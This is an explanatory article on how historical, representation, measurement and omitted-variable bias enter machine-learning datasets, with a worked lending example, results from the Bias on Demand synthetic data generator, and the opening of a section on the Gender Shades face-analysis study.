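# Historical, Representation, Measurement and Omitted-Variable Bias in Algorithms

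## The four biases and where each enters a dataset

Algorithmic bias is the tendency of a computer system to give some groups worse or less favourable results than others. Systems can learn this bias from data, and *Bias on Demand* (Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) names four mechanisms as the "core building blocks" of most bias that arises this way. Historical bias is an unjust difference between groups that exists in the world and therefore appears even in accurate data. Representation bias means the data has too few examples, or only unusual ones, of some part of the population. Measurement bias is error in a recorded quantity that differs between groups. Omitted-variable bias occurs when a relevant quantity is missing from the data and its effect is attributed to the quantities that remain.

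A remedy for one of the four biases can be useless against another. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with an invented example of two engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses smiles on women more often than on men. She adds pictures of women until the dataset has as many women as men, and the detector gets better at women's faces. Her co-worker uses human assessors' ratings of job candidates to build a model that predicts who is suitable, but it rarely picks women. He also collects many more rated women, but the model does not improve.

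The smile detector was trained on too few pictures of women, but there was nothing wrong with the pictures themselves. The hiring model was trained on assessors' opinions. If assessors mark women down, adding more of their ratings only makes the model reproduce that bias more precisely.

### How a model learns, and how to check it by group

Suppose a bank gathers records of past borrowers to help it decide on loans. Each record holds features, such as income, occupation and debt history, and a label that shows whether the borrower repaid the loan. A learning algorithm adjusts a rule that turns features into predictions until those predictions differ from the labels as little as possible. Suresh and Guttag describe a similar case with 1,000 records in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, the 2021 revision of their paper. The team fits candidate rules on 600 records, uses 100 to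 choose between them, and tests the chosen rule on the remaining 300, which it has kept separate. The finished model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the bank picks a threshold above which it lends.

The bank wants to know whether an applicant is creditworthy. Nobody can observe this target quantity directly, so the bank uses the repayment record as a proxy. Features can be proxies too, sometimes for things the bank never meant to ask about. Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning*, give the example of a postcode, which looks harmless but correlates with race where neighbourhoods are segregated. A lender who relies on it can end up refusing loans along racial lines.

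Checking whether a model treats groups differently requires counting its results for each group. In a made-up example, the bank tests its model on 200 past borrowers whose repayment it already knows. The model gives each borrower a score of either 0.8 or 0.2, and the bank would lend only to those with 0.8.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Past borrowers | 100 | 100 |
| Score 0.8 (approve) | 50, of whom 40 repaid | 20, of whom 16 repaid |
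| Score 0.2 (refuse) | 50, of whom 10 repaid | 80, of whom 16 repaid |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 40 of 50, or 80% | 16 of 32, or 50% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable decision, written P(D = 1 | A = a), where D = 1 is a favourable decision and A = a is membership of group a. A model with equal selection rates satisfies demographic parity, also called statistical parity or independence. American employment guidelines have contained a rough version of this test since 1978. An employer may face a discrimination claim if it hires one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of another (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020, *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*). Women's selection rate here is two-fifths of men's.

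The true positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A = a), is the share of people who had the outcome, in this case those who repaid, that the model correctly identified. The model would have approved 80% of the men who repaid but only half of the women who did.

Calibration compares the scores with what happened. Among people with a score of 0.8, 80% of the men and 80% of the women repaid. Among those with a score of 0.2, 20% of each group did. A score means the same thing for men and women, so the model is perfectly calibrated, even though it looks bad on the other two measures.

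That conflict extends beyond this example. Mehrabi and colleagues cite a proof by Kleinberg and co-authors that calibration and equal error rates cannot hold together outside special cases. Raising women's selection rate to 50% would not settle the matter either, because the bank would have to approve 30 women with a score of 0.2, and about 24 of them would default if the records are right. Whether the records are right is a separate problem, and most of the difficulty in this subject comes from it. Unlike selection rate, the true positive rate and calibration both depend on the label.

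Hiding group membership from a model, known as blinding or fairness through unawareness, often achieves very little. If the women in the bank's data have lower incomes, its model will score them lower even if it has never seen anybody's sex. Blinding can also do harm. If a test understates one group's ability by 50 points, a model can learn to add the points back only if it knows who belongs to the group. Blinding can work, mainly when past decision-makers skewed the label against a group but the features carry no trace of membership. Whether to blind therefore depends on which bias is present, as Baumann and colleagues confirm by simulation.

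### From the world to the spreadsheet

Suresh and Guttag describe how a dataset is made as a chain of functions. X is the true features and Y is the true outcome, the quantities a model-builder would use if they were available. A sampling function s selects the n people in the data from the N people in the target population. Then a measurement function r maps X to the recorded features X′, and another, t, maps Y to the recorded label Y′.

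X, Y for N people → *s* → X, Y for n people → *r, t* → X′, Y′ for n people

The model-builder wants the rule that leads from X to Y, but the algorithm can only learn a rule that leads from X′ to Y′, using data from only n people. Baumann and colleagues use nearly the same scheme. They write the real relationship as Y = f(X) + ε, where ε is the part of Y that the features don't explain, and add one function that produces the recorded features and another that produces the recorded outcomes. They include sampling in those two functions instead of giving it its own symbol.

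**Historical bias** is already in X and Y before anyone samples or records anything. Suresh and Guttag's example is an image search for "CEO". In 2018 women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, the list of the largest American companies, so a search engine that showed 5% women would match the facts. Suresh and Guttag think that a range of people, including those the results affect, should weigh the harm and decide whether it should show that share, and they note that Google had changed its results to show more women. A statistician could not find an error in the original results. Suresh and Guttag call historical bias a normative concern because the objection is to the state of the world and to a product that repeats it. Even a perfectly recorded outcome can have this bias. They point out that an exact count of crimes might still reflect the history that led to more crime in poorer neighbourhoods.

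**Representation bias** enters during sampling. ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs, took about 45% of its images from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Shankar and co-authors, whose work Suresh and Guttag report, found that a classifier trained on ImageNet did worse on pictures of subjects such as bridegrooms when the pictures came from Pakistan or India. A sample can also be out of date or from the wrong place. Data that represents Boston may not represent Indianapolis, or Boston thirty years later.

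Representation bias can occur even with perfect sampling. If pregnant people make up 5% of adults aged 18 to 40, a faithful sample of those adults still gives a medical model little data on pregnancy. Baumann and colleagues hold that a random shortage of one group cannot create disparities alone and can only worsen existing ones. They see the danger in a skewed shortage, for example when the only members of a minority in the data have low incomes. Their view is compatible with the pregnancy example because the effect of a random shortage depends on whether the same rule holds for everybody. If income predicts repayment identically in both groups, the model can learn the rule from the majority and apply it to the minority without losing accuracy. But a model that has seen few women will learn men's signs of a heart attack, even if women's signs differ.

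**Measurement bias** enters with r and t. The method of recording may differ between groups. Suresh and Guttag imagine a company that uses the number of errors it records for each factory worker as a proxy for the quality of their work. One site has stricter monitoring, so its workers appear to make more errors, and the gap grows if managers respond by monitoring that site still more closely. The accuracy of the record may also differ between groups. In medicine, "diagnosed with the condition" is a poor proxy for "has the condition" if doctors miss it more often in women, as Suresh and Guttag report for conditions where pain is a symptom. A proxy may also be too narrow for everyone but hurt some people more. A college that defines a successful student by grade average ignores other kinds of success, which may be more common in some groups than in others.

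With enough data, a model trained on numerical labels that contain random error converges on the rule it would have learned from the true quantities. Suresh and Guttag therefore consider random error less of a worry, but this is too optimistic about features. Random error in a feature makes the underlying quantity look less informative than it is, and more data of the same quality won't fix that.

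**Omitted-variable bias** comes from the choice of variables. Mehrabi and colleagues illustrate it with a company whose model predicts which customers will cancel a subscription. The model works well until a competitor offers the same service at half the price. Many customers then leave, which the model does not predict because it has no variable for competitors. The example clearly illustrates a missing variable, but it is poorly suited to studying bias between groups because no group fares worse than another.

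Baumann and colleagues argue that leaving out a relevant variable cannot, in general, create disparities unless a remaining variable already depends on group membership. Suppose a lender drops salary from the data but keeps neighbourhood. Salary affects repayment, and neighbourhood is related to salary, so the algorithm gives neighbourhood the weight that salary would have had. If a minority lives mostly in poorer districts for reasons other than salary, the model penalises its well-paid members by giving them the score of their less well-paid neighbours, even though every value in the data is correct. Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide* that modellers sometimes omit a variable on purpose because it might act as a proxy for a protected group.

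Collecting more data changes s, which was the source of the smile detector's problem. The hiring model's problem was in t, and each newly rated candidate passed through the same t as the old ones. Suresh and Guttag also point out that anyone who fixes a model by adding data is assuming, usually without saying so, that r and t are acceptable. In their 2021 revision, they allow one exception for historical bias, where a team can deliberately over-sample or under-sample, rather than collect more of the same data, so that the dataset departs from the unjust world it came from.

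### Where the list of four came from, and who disagrees with it

Suresh and Guttag's 2019 paper listed six sources of harm over the life of a system. They were historical, representation and measurement bias, plus aggregation bias (using one model for groups that need different ones), evaluation bias (testing on unsuitable data) and deployment bias (using a model for a job it was not built for). The 2021 revision added learning bias, which covers training choices that widen gaps in performance. Neither list includes omitted-variable bias.

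Mehrabi and colleagues adopted much of this and expanded it to nineteen main types, arranged around a loop in which data shapes algorithms, algorithms shape what users do, and users generate new data. Their survey made omitted-variable bias a separate type and placed it with measurement and representation bias on the part of the loop from data to algorithm. It placed historical bias on the part from user to data.

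Baumann and colleagues kept the four types from that long list that they regard as fundamental to data generation. They also defined the arrows of the loop more precisely. Historical bias changes the phenomenon under study and therefore the data, while the other three types change only the data.

The first point of dispute is whether omitted variables belong in a separate category. Suresh and Guttag's 2019 definition of measurement bias covers features and labels that "leave out important factors", which makes omission a kind of bad recording. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, had similarly treated it as something that can happen when true features turn into observed ones. This is logical, since an omitted feature is one that r maps to nothing. But the practical argument for a separate category seems stronger. A badly recorded feature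 has faulty values to correct. When a feature is omitted, the recorded values may all be accurate, and the damage appears in the weights of other features, where checking the data entry would not reveal it.

Label bias, a systematic error in the label against some group, is harder to classify because it fits two categories. Suresh and Guttag class the assessors' ratings in the hiring example as measurement bias, since the ratings stand in for real qualification. Baumann and colleagues also allow for measurement bias on the label, but they class the bias as historical when the thing to predict is itself slanted "because it is the outcome of some human decision". Both descriptions can fit the same ratings, and the choice between them depends on what the model should predict. The ratings are an accurate record of an unjust practice if the model should predict whom the company's assessors will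 like, but a faulty measurement if it should predict who can do the job.

In 2019, Suresh and Guttag placed historical bias, together with measurement bias, under the functions r and t, but in 2021 they moved it to the distribution of X and Y across the whole population. The later placement is better because their definition of historical bias assumes perfect measurement.

Inconsistent names add to the confusion. Friedler and colleagues use "structural bias" for distortion between true and observed features, so Hertweck and colleagues renamed it measurement bias. Baumann and colleagues list "structural bias" as another name for historical bias. Readers therefore have to check which of two opposite meanings a paper intends. Official documents classify these biases differently again. Barr and colleagues compare the research literature with ISO/IEC TR 24027, a 2022 technical report on bias in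 AI systems from the international standards bodies. The report places representation bias under selection bias and lists omitted variables among "data characteristics". Barr and colleagues also point out that the European Union's AI Act defines neither bias nor fairness.

### Unequal scores, and what one has to assume about them

Historical and measurement bias can look exactly alike in a dataset. Baumann and colleagues use the example of the SAT, the American college admission test, on which one group scores lower on average. The test may be accurate, and the group may have weaker skills because it had worse schools, which is historical bias. Or the groups may be equally skilled and the test unfair, which is measurement bias. In either case, the admissions office sees the same scores, correlated with group membership.

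Friedler and colleagues distinguish a construct space, which holds the qualities a decision ought to rest on, from an observed space, which holds the measurements, and a decision space, which holds the outcomes. For example, a college might care about grit but have only a questionnaire about it. Since nobody can observe the construct space directly, anyone who wants to prove that a procedure is fair has to assume something about it. Friedler and colleagues formalise two such assumptions.

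Under "what you see is what you get", the measured distance between any two people differs from the true distance by no more than some small ε, for which the paper suggests a value like 0.01. Under "we're all equal", the groups have nearly the same distribution of true qualities. The first assumption concerns the link between truth and measurement and the second concerns only the truth, so neither is the negation of the other. But they conflict when the scores show a substantial gap between the groups, because anyone who believes the groups are equal then has to conclude that the test is distorting something.

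Each assumption calls for a different procedure. If measurements are accurate, a college that treats applicants with similar records similarly will also treat similar people similarly, at least when its decisions are graded. Friedler and colleagues prove that this form of fairness fails for yes-or-no decisions, because two nearly identical applicants can always fall on opposite sides of the cutoff. If the groups are equal, giving them equal outcomes undoes the distortion. If the groups differ somewhat and the test exaggerates the difference, equal outcomes would overcorrect, which Friedler and colleagues count as discrimination against the group with the stronger skills.

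"We're all equal" can be read in two ways, though. Friedler and colleagues allow a second reading, in which the groups do differ today but a decision-maker should treat them as if they did not, because the causes were outside their members' control. They merge the two readings because the mathematics is the same. Hertweck and colleagues object that the moral question differs, and they add a fourth space, for innate potential, before the other three. They use "life's bias" for what comes between potential and realised ability, such as schools, family income, connections and stereotypes. With this added space, one can hold that groups have equal potential but unequal skills, and that the test measures those skills accurately. Most talk of historical bias takes this position for granted. Baumann and colleagues make it explicit by stating that historical bias is present only if equal potential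 is assumed.

Equal potential is not enough, because the difference also has to be unjust. Hertweck and colleagues mention the view that parents do no wrong by reading bedtime stories to their children, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and raises those children's test scores. On that view, the resulting gap calls for no correction. A luck egalitarian, who regards inequalities as unjust when people are not responsible for them, would disagree. Hertweck and colleagues conclude that knowing whether differences in the features are just does not by itself settle whether a model should equalise selection rates.

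The bank's table records that 50 men and 32 women repaid, but it does little to show which bias produced the gap. Hertweck and colleagues take two explanations for such a gap from the philosopher Reuben Binns. Women may more often be single parents and find repayment harder, in which case the count of 32 is accurate and the bias is historical. Or lenders may have let men pay late without penalty while holding women to the deadline. Suppose that 18 women whom the bank recorded as defaulters would have counted as repayers under the men's terms, and that all 18 had a score of 0.2. Then 50 women were good borrowers, the same number as the men. The model's true positive rate for women is 16 out of 50, or 32%, rather than the 50% the bank calculates. The model's calibration, which looked perfect in the bank's records, also fails, since 34 of the 80 women with a score of 0.2 were good borrowers,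 more than twice the share that the score implies.

The table is identical under both explanations. Under the first, approving more women means accepting more defaults to address an injustice that began outside the bank. Under the second, the bank is turning away good customers and should correct its labels. Distinguishing between them requires evidence from outside the table, such as a log of who received an extension. Friedler and colleagues cite evidence of this kind for the SAT. The research found that some verbal questions work differently for African-American test-takers, so equal ability need not produce equal scores.

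## A simulation that adds the biases one at a time

A bank that has only its own loan records cannot tell whether women repaid less often or its clerks recorded their repayments unfairly. A simulation avoids this problem because the researcher decides what is true before adding any bias. *Bias on Demand*, by Baumann and colleagues, presents a generator of artificial datasets with a separate setting for each bias. The researchers can train a model on biased records and then compare its decisions with the true outcomes.

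### The equations

In a lending example, A is the group, with 0 for men and 1 for women. R is a resource that helps people repay, such as salary. Q is a second feature, such as the part of the city they live in. A higher Q makes repayment less likely. S is a hidden score that adds these influences together. Y is the true outcome, 1 for a good borrower and 0 for a bad one.

In the table, h stands for the strength of a historical bias and m for the strength of a measurement bias, followed by the variable it acts on. (The paper writes them all as β with indices.)

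| Quantity | Equation | Bias it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Group | A = 1 with probability 0.5, otherwise 0 | |
| Resource | R = random draw − hR·A | historical, on R |
| Second feature | Q = number of successes in 3 tries, each with probability 1 / (1 + exp(αRQ·R − hQ·A)) | historical, on Q |
| Score | S = αR·R − αQ·Q − hY·A + noise | historical, on Y |
| Outcome | Y = 1 if S > c, otherwise 0 | |
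| Recorded resource | R′ = R − mR·A + noise | measurement, on R |
| Recorded score | S′ = S − mY·A + noise | measurement, on Y |
| Recorded outcome | Y′ = 1 if S′ > c, otherwise 0 | |

Each noise term is a separate random number from a bell curve centred on zero. The weights αR and αQ control how much R and Q matter to the score, and αRQ lets salary influence where people live. The cutoff c is the average recorded score across both groups. Baumann and colleagues chose it so that neither group would get almost all good or almost all bad labels.

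Every bias term is multiplied by A, so it is zero for men. The historical terms are in the equations for real quantities, so they also affect the variables that depend on those quantities. A lower R lowers S, and a lower S makes Y = 1 less likely. The measurement terms change only the records, not people's real salaries or creditworthiness.

The generator creates the other two biases by removing data instead of adding a term. For representation bias, it removes women from the dataset, either at random or by keeping only those with the lowest R. For omitted-variable bias, it removes the R column before training.

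### One example by hand

Baumann's doctoral thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), reprints the paper's supplement, which gives the exact settings. R averages 6 and comes from a gamma distribution, which has a long right tail, as salaries do. Q averages 1.5, because each of its three tries succeeds half the time and αRQ is 0. The score adds R with weight 1 and subtracts Q with weight 2, so it averages 6 − 2 × 1.5 = 3.

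Now give each bias in turn a strength of 3.

| Averages | Real R | Recorded R | Real S | Recorded S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Women, historical bias on R | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Women, measurement bias on R | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Women, historical bias on Y | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Women, measurement bias on Y | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

With historical bias on R, women actually have less money, and their average score drops to 0. The cutoff is the overall average, 1.5, so a typical man scores above it and a typical woman below it. With measurement bias on R, the bank sees the same low salaries for women as before, but their real salaries still average 6 and they are as likely as men to be good borrowers.

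A shift of 3 is about 0.7 of R's standard deviation. The experiments go up to a shift of 9, which would make women's average salary −3, so the upper end of the range is a stress test with unrealistic salaries.

The bank could distinguish the two biases on R if it trusted its labels. Under historical bias, men and women with the same recorded salary repay equally often. Under measurement bias, a woman with a recorded salary of 3 is more likely to repay than a man with the same recorded salary, because her true salary is higher. The bank could not distinguish the two biases on Y this way, because they leave the same averages in both recorded columns.

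### The design and the bias-free baseline

For each scenario, Baumann and colleagues generated 100,000 people. They trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, on two thirds of the people and tested it on the rest. They compared an ordinary model with a blinded one that never receives A. After training, they also adjusted the ordinary model by giving each group its own cutoff to equalise either selection rates or true positive rates.

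Separate cutoffs are the best possible rule for both of those goals, but not always for others. If the bank wants approved men and approved women to repay at the same rate, its best rule may be to approve the lowest-scoring members of one group and refuse the highest-scoring ones.

With every bias switched off, accuracy was 0.86, and both groups had a selection rate of 0.43 and a true positive rate of 0.82. The model still made mistakes because the score contains noise that no feature can predict. The selection rate was below half because a few very high values of R raise the average score, and therefore the cutoff, above most people's scores.

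### When blinding works and when it backfires

The 2023 paper presents most of its results as curves, but *Investigating Bias with a Synthetic Data Generator* (Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues, 2022) gives exact figures for an earlier version of the model, which draws R from a bell curve instead of a gamma distribution. The 2022 paper does not average its results over repeated runs, so differences of a percentage point or less may be chance. The gap below is the difference between the groups' selection rates in percentage points, and accuracy is the percentage of decisions that match the true outcome.

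| Bias added | Gap, ordinary model | Gap, blinded model | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, blinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| Historical, on R | 12.6 | 12.9 | 86.7 | 86.6 |
| Measurement, on R | 0.8 | 7.4 | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Historical, on Y | 11.2 | 0.1 | 86.5 | 85.5 |
| Measurement, on Y | 11.2 | 0.1 | 83.3 | 84.5 |
| Random undersampling | 0.7 | 0.6 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
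| Omission of R | 1.2 | 1.2 | 62.8 | 62.8 |

Blinding did nothing against historical bias on R, because women's lower salaries already lower their scores and A adds nothing.

Equalising selection rates closed the gap, but it requires the bank to lower its cutoff for women and approve some who will default. In the 2023 runs, the loss of accuracy grew with the bias, and the groups moved further apart on other measures, such as the share of approved people who repaid. Equalising true positive rates instead did not reduce overall accuracy and brought the selection rates closer together, but it also widened the gap in repayment among approved people.

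The result for measurement bias on R is the strongest argument against blinding as a default. The ordinary model used A to correct women's understated salaries and kept the gap to 0.8 points. Its accuracy fell mainly because the recorded salary also contains random noise. The blinded model must give a man and a woman with the same recorded salary the same estimate, which falls between their real salaries and is therefore too high for the man and too low for the woman. The gap rose to 7.4 points, although men and women in the simulation were equally creditworthy. Baumann and colleagues found the same pattern on every fairness measure they used, in runs framed as college admissions, with an SAT score as the recorded measure of skill.

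Blinding looks best when the historical bias is on Y. The penalty applies to women directly and doesn't affect R or Q, so a model without A cannot reproduce it. In practice, a penalty on women's repayment would usually also affect their income, savings or job history.

Historical bias on Q behaved like historical bias on R, but its effect was smaller and levelled off at a strength of about 4. Q's upper limit of 3 explains the smaller effect better than Baumann's claim that Q has a lower weight, since the listed weights are 2 for Q and 1 for R. At a strength of 4, women's average Q is already 2.95, and even at the maximum strength the bias can lower their average score by only 3 points, compared with 9 for the same setting on R.

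### Why a biased label passes its own checks

In the table, the two biases on Y produce the same gaps, 11.2 points for the ordinary model and 0.1 for the blinded one. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) explains that historical and measurement bias on the label are mathematically equivalent in this generator, and that the separate settings only represent different sources of bias. Both subtract a fixed amount from women's scores before the cutoff turns the scores into labels. The records differ only in the extra random noise that the measurement version adds.

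The two experiments train nearly the same model on nearly the same data but score it against different answers. If the bias is historical, the records are right, and blinding lowers accuracy by a point. If the bias comes from measurement, the records are wrong, and blinding raises accuracy by 1.2 points. A bank testing against its own records would see accuracy fall in both cases, and in the second it might reject the blinded model even though that model is more accurate.

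Suppose the measurement bias on Y is 3, which in Baumann and colleagues' lending example means that clerks are stricter with women about late payments. Anyone with a real score above the cutoff of 1.5 is a good borrower, but, ignoring noise, the records show a woman as one only if her real score is above 4.5. The bank therefore records women with real scores between 1.5 and 4.5 as bad borrowers, although they are good ones.

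The bank's checks then go wrong in ways it cannot see:

- Calibration looks fine, because the model's scores match the records. Both understate how many women were good borrowers.
- The true positive rate leaves out the women between 1.5 and 4.5, because it counts only people whom the records show as good. Refusing these women even improves the model's measured accuracy.
- If the bank adjusts its cutoffs until the true positive rates match, they match only among recorded good borrowers. The report shows a fair model, while good female borrowers still have a worse chance of approval than good male ones.

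Only blinding and equal selection rates fixed the problem in these runs, and neither uses the label to decide how to treat the groups. The blinded model still learns from bad labels, but it cannot connect the error to women when R and Q are the same for both groups.

Equal selection rates worked because the bias lowered every woman's score by the same amount. The women stayed in the right order, so a lower cutoff for them undid the bias exactly. Baumann also reports an experiment with a non-uniform bias, in which clerks are stricter than usual with women whose salary is below the median and more lenient than usual with women above it. Changing the single cutoff for women can change how many of them the bank approves, but it cannot correct their order. Equalising selection rates therefore closed the gap in approvals but did little for the other measures. Blinding still removed the disparities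 between groups.

This makes equal selection rates look more dependable in the main experiments than they are likely to be elsewhere, because a clerk's prejudice or a doctor's missed diagnosis would rarely lower everybody's score by the same amount.

### Missing people and missing variables

Random undersampling had almost no effect. Baumann began with one woman for every hundred men, about 500 women to 50,000 men, and the results were stable. They became unstable only at extreme settings, some with as few as four or five women. The generator applies the same rule to women and men, so what the forest learned from the roughly 33,000 men in its training data also held for women.

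The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when groups follow different rules, such as when men and women have different signs of a heart attack. It also uses 100,000 people in total, so the model always has enough data overall.

Removing women with high R created gaps between women and men in both selection rates and true positive rates. The women who remained were poorer, so the model approved fewer of them, while men's selection rate barely changed. This is weaker evidence of unfair treatment than it may seem, because an accurate model would also select fewer women from a poorer group, and the lower rate doesn't show that the model would misjudge the richer women who were removed. The results also became unstable once there were fewer than about one woman for every ten men.

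In the earlier version, dropping R cut accuracy from 86.4% to 62.8% and left a gap of only 1.2 points. With no other bias present, the remaining features are unrelated to group membership, so the model gets worse for everyone about equally.

The result is very different when R carries historical bias. Castelnovo and colleagues found that the gap rose from 12.6 points with R in the data to 36.7 without it. Without R, the forest had no direct data on salary, so it used A as a substitute and treated women as poor on average, including those who were not. With only Q and A left, it had to make the same decision for everyone who shared the same values of both. If Q had the same distribution as in the 2023 paper, 37.5% of people would have a Q of exactly 1. A gap of 36.7 points is about what would result if the model approved the men in that group and refused the women.

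In this case blinding reduced the gap to 1.2 points, although it had been useless while R was in the data. It worked only because Q was unrelated to the group. Castelnovo and colleagues also simulated a case where both R and Q differ between groups but the differences nearly cancel out, so the outcomes are almost equal. An ordinary model with both features had a gap of 0.1 points. Without R the gap was 9.8 points, and without R and A it was 27.1. Removing R, like a lender dropping salary but keeping neighbourhood, leaves nothing to offset the group difference in Q. A model that includes the group can correct for part of that difference.

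### Two biases at once

Baumann combined historical and measurement bias at equal strength, first on R and then on Y, and the effects accumulated both times. The figures from Castelnovo and colleagues show how close the combined effect can be to the sum of the separate effects.

| Biases combined | Sum of the separate gaps | Gap, ordinary model | Gap, blinded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical and measurement, both on R | 13.4 | 11.8 | 19.1 |
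| Historical and measurement, both on Y | 22.4 | 23.1 | 0.2 |
| Historical on R, measurement on Y | 23.8 | 25.1 | 13.1 |

In the last row, blinding the model reduces the gap from 25.1 to 13.1 points by removing all of the label bias and none of the historical bias on R. A bank that sees this drop might wrongly conclude that blinding is a partial remedy and that a stronger measure of the same kind would close the rest of the gap. The remaining 13.1 points need a different remedy, or a decision that they are acceptable.

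In the first row, blinding makes things worse because the ordinary model corrects the false part of the salary gap and keeps the real part, while the blinded model reproduces both.

The effects of combined biases don't always simply add up, though. Omitting R is nearly harmless alone but triples the gap from historical bias, and two historical biases can hide each other. Baumann also says that heavy undersampling might make a group's other biases less visible, and that combined biases are harder to interpret and need more research. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025) found in *No evaluation without fair representation* that the type of bias in the data affects how well remedies work, and they also call for research on combinations.

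Baumann and colleagues do not present their equations as a general model of bias. They mention that a historical bias could change the spread of salaries within a group instead of the average, and that the relationships between variables need not be linear. The bias strengths are also arbitrary. The experiments don't show whether real measurement bias is closer to 0.5 or to 9, so the explanations for the results apply to real systems better than the effect sizes do.

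### What later users found

Researchers have used the generator to create datasets with a known bias. *Where to Intervene?* (2026), a benchmark of fairness methods on privacy-protected synthetic data, uses it alongside real datasets. One of its configurations isolates bias on the label, and another isolates bias on a feature. The benchmark's designers adjusted the settings until the fairness measures showed strong bias. This makes the test demanding but leaves open how the methods would handle mild bias.

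Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, used the generator to study a lender that keeps learning from its own decisions. After an initial quarter with complete data, the lender sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it gives loans to. It therefore never finds out when it has refused someone who would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels.

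The simulation compared five policies. The simplest approves the applicants with the highest predicted chance of repaying. Three others also lend to some applicants whose predictions are uncertain, to learn about them, and choose them at random, by their predicted chance of repaying, or by how uncertain the prediction is. The fifth, called counterfactual utility maximisation, trains the model on the loans it made and on an estimate of whether refused applicants would have repaid.

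No policy was best under every bias. The fifth policy did well on fairness when the label was biased, but it did worst of the five when R was mismeasured, because its estimates for refused applicants relied on the faulty R. All five left large gaps when a historical bias on the outcome affected members of the group who had high R. Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues call this interaction proxy bias in *BiasOnDemand*, the generator's code release.

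It is less clear how much profit the fifth policy costs. Lee and colleagues conclude that it improves fairness at little or no cost in profit, but it was consistently the least profitable policy in their fuller comparison. Lending to uncertain applicants according to their predicted chance of repaying was the most profitable policy under nearly every bias, so a lender should expect to give up some profit by choosing the fairer fifth policy instead.

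Adriaensen and colleagues tried to correct the bias directly instead of imposing a fairness measure. They wrote the suspected bias as a rule in ProbLog, a programming language for rules that hold with a stated probability. For example, a rule might state that lenders refuse 10% of good borrowers from a poor neighbourhood. A neural network predicts the true label, the rule distorts that prediction, and training compares the distorted version with the recorded label. The rule accounts for the bias, so the network does not have to learn it.

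They tested this on a rebuilt version of the generator with 10,000 people, in which biases flip yes-or-no values instead of shifting numbers. When they supplied the right type and probability of bias, the method came close to a network trained on unbiased data, whether the bias was historical, on the label or in the measurement of features. When the groups really differed, the method removed the false part of the gap and kept the real part, while the competing fairness methods removed the whole gap.

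Someone has to supply the probability, because the method cannot learn it from the biased data alone. Different combinations of network and rule fit the records equally well. Small errors in the supplied probability did little harm when the true value was 0.3. Adriaensen and colleagues calculate that about 184 suitable cases with known true labels are enough to estimate such a probability to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. For a bias against women in lending, those would be 184 women known to be good borrowers. A bank with biased records lacks that information and would have to run a separate check to get it.

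They also tested the method on records of 856 students. It used annotators' guesses about who would pass an exam, and earlier researchers had primed those annotators to be biased against male students. The method predicted the actual exam results better than the competing fairness methods did, but it fell further short of a network trained on those results than it had in the simulation. Adriaensen and colleagues think the gap was probably larger because the guesses contained other biases that the program did not describe.

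## Face analysis trained and tested on too few dark-skinned women

Removing women at random from the simulated loan data did almost no harm, because the same rule held for both sexes. Under-representation often matters little in real tabular data too. Photographs are harder to work with because a model must learn which patterns among many thousands of pixels are useful, and patterns that distinguish men from women among light-skinned Europeans may work less well among dark-skinned Africans. The best-known evidence of such a failure is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested commercial software that labels faces as male or female.

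### How a small share of the data leads to a high error rate

Training searches for the rule with the lowest average error, so a group's errors count in proportion to its share of the data. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the data and the model misclassifies 40% of its members. Those errors add 0.05 × 40 = 2 percentage points to the average. If the model misclassifies 1% of everyone else, its overall error is just under 3%, which will look acceptable to a developer who checks only that figure.

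The same weighting affects what the model learns. Suppose training could either cut the small group's error rate from 40% to 30% or cut everyone else's from 1% to 0.4%. The first change would lower the average error rate by 0.5 points and the second by 0.57, so training would favour the majority. If the small group made up 25% of the data, the first change would lower the average by 2.5 points and the second by 0.45, so training would favour the small group.

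Having few examples of a group also makes what a model learns about that group less certain, as Suresh and Guttag point out. For a simple average, uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so an estimate from 500 pictures is more than four times as uncertain as one from 9,500. Counting each of the 500 pictures 19 times would give both groups equal weight in training, but the model would still have only 500 different pictures of the smaller group to learn from.

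What a developer should collect depends on why the examples are scarce. They may be scarce because a group is rarer in the data than in the population. In ImageNet, for example, only about 3% of the pictures come from China and India, which together have more than a third of the world's people. Sampling countries in proportion to their populations would do a lot to fix this.

Proportional sampling does not help a group that is rare in the population, such as pregnant people, so the developer has to over-sample that group.

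A dataset can also include many members of a group who are not typical of it. Buolamwini and Gebru note that a dataset could contain many Black people and still represent dark-skinned people badly if most of the Black people in it had lighter skin. Counting people by race would not reveal this, so they classified faces by skin type instead.

Collection methods can cause these shortages without anyone intending it. Researchers often build face datasets by running a face detector over many pictures. If the detector tends to miss certain faces, those faces never enter the dataset, and later software trained on it cannot learn from them.

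### The Gender Shades test

Buolamwini and Gebru needed pictures of men and women with a wide range of skin types. They used the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament, which governments had posted online under permissive licences. The members came from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, all countries with a high share of women in parliament. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Buolamwini and Gebru called types I to III lighter and types IV to VI darker. Darker women made up 21.3% of the set, darker men 25.0%, lighter women 23.3% and lighter men 30.3%.

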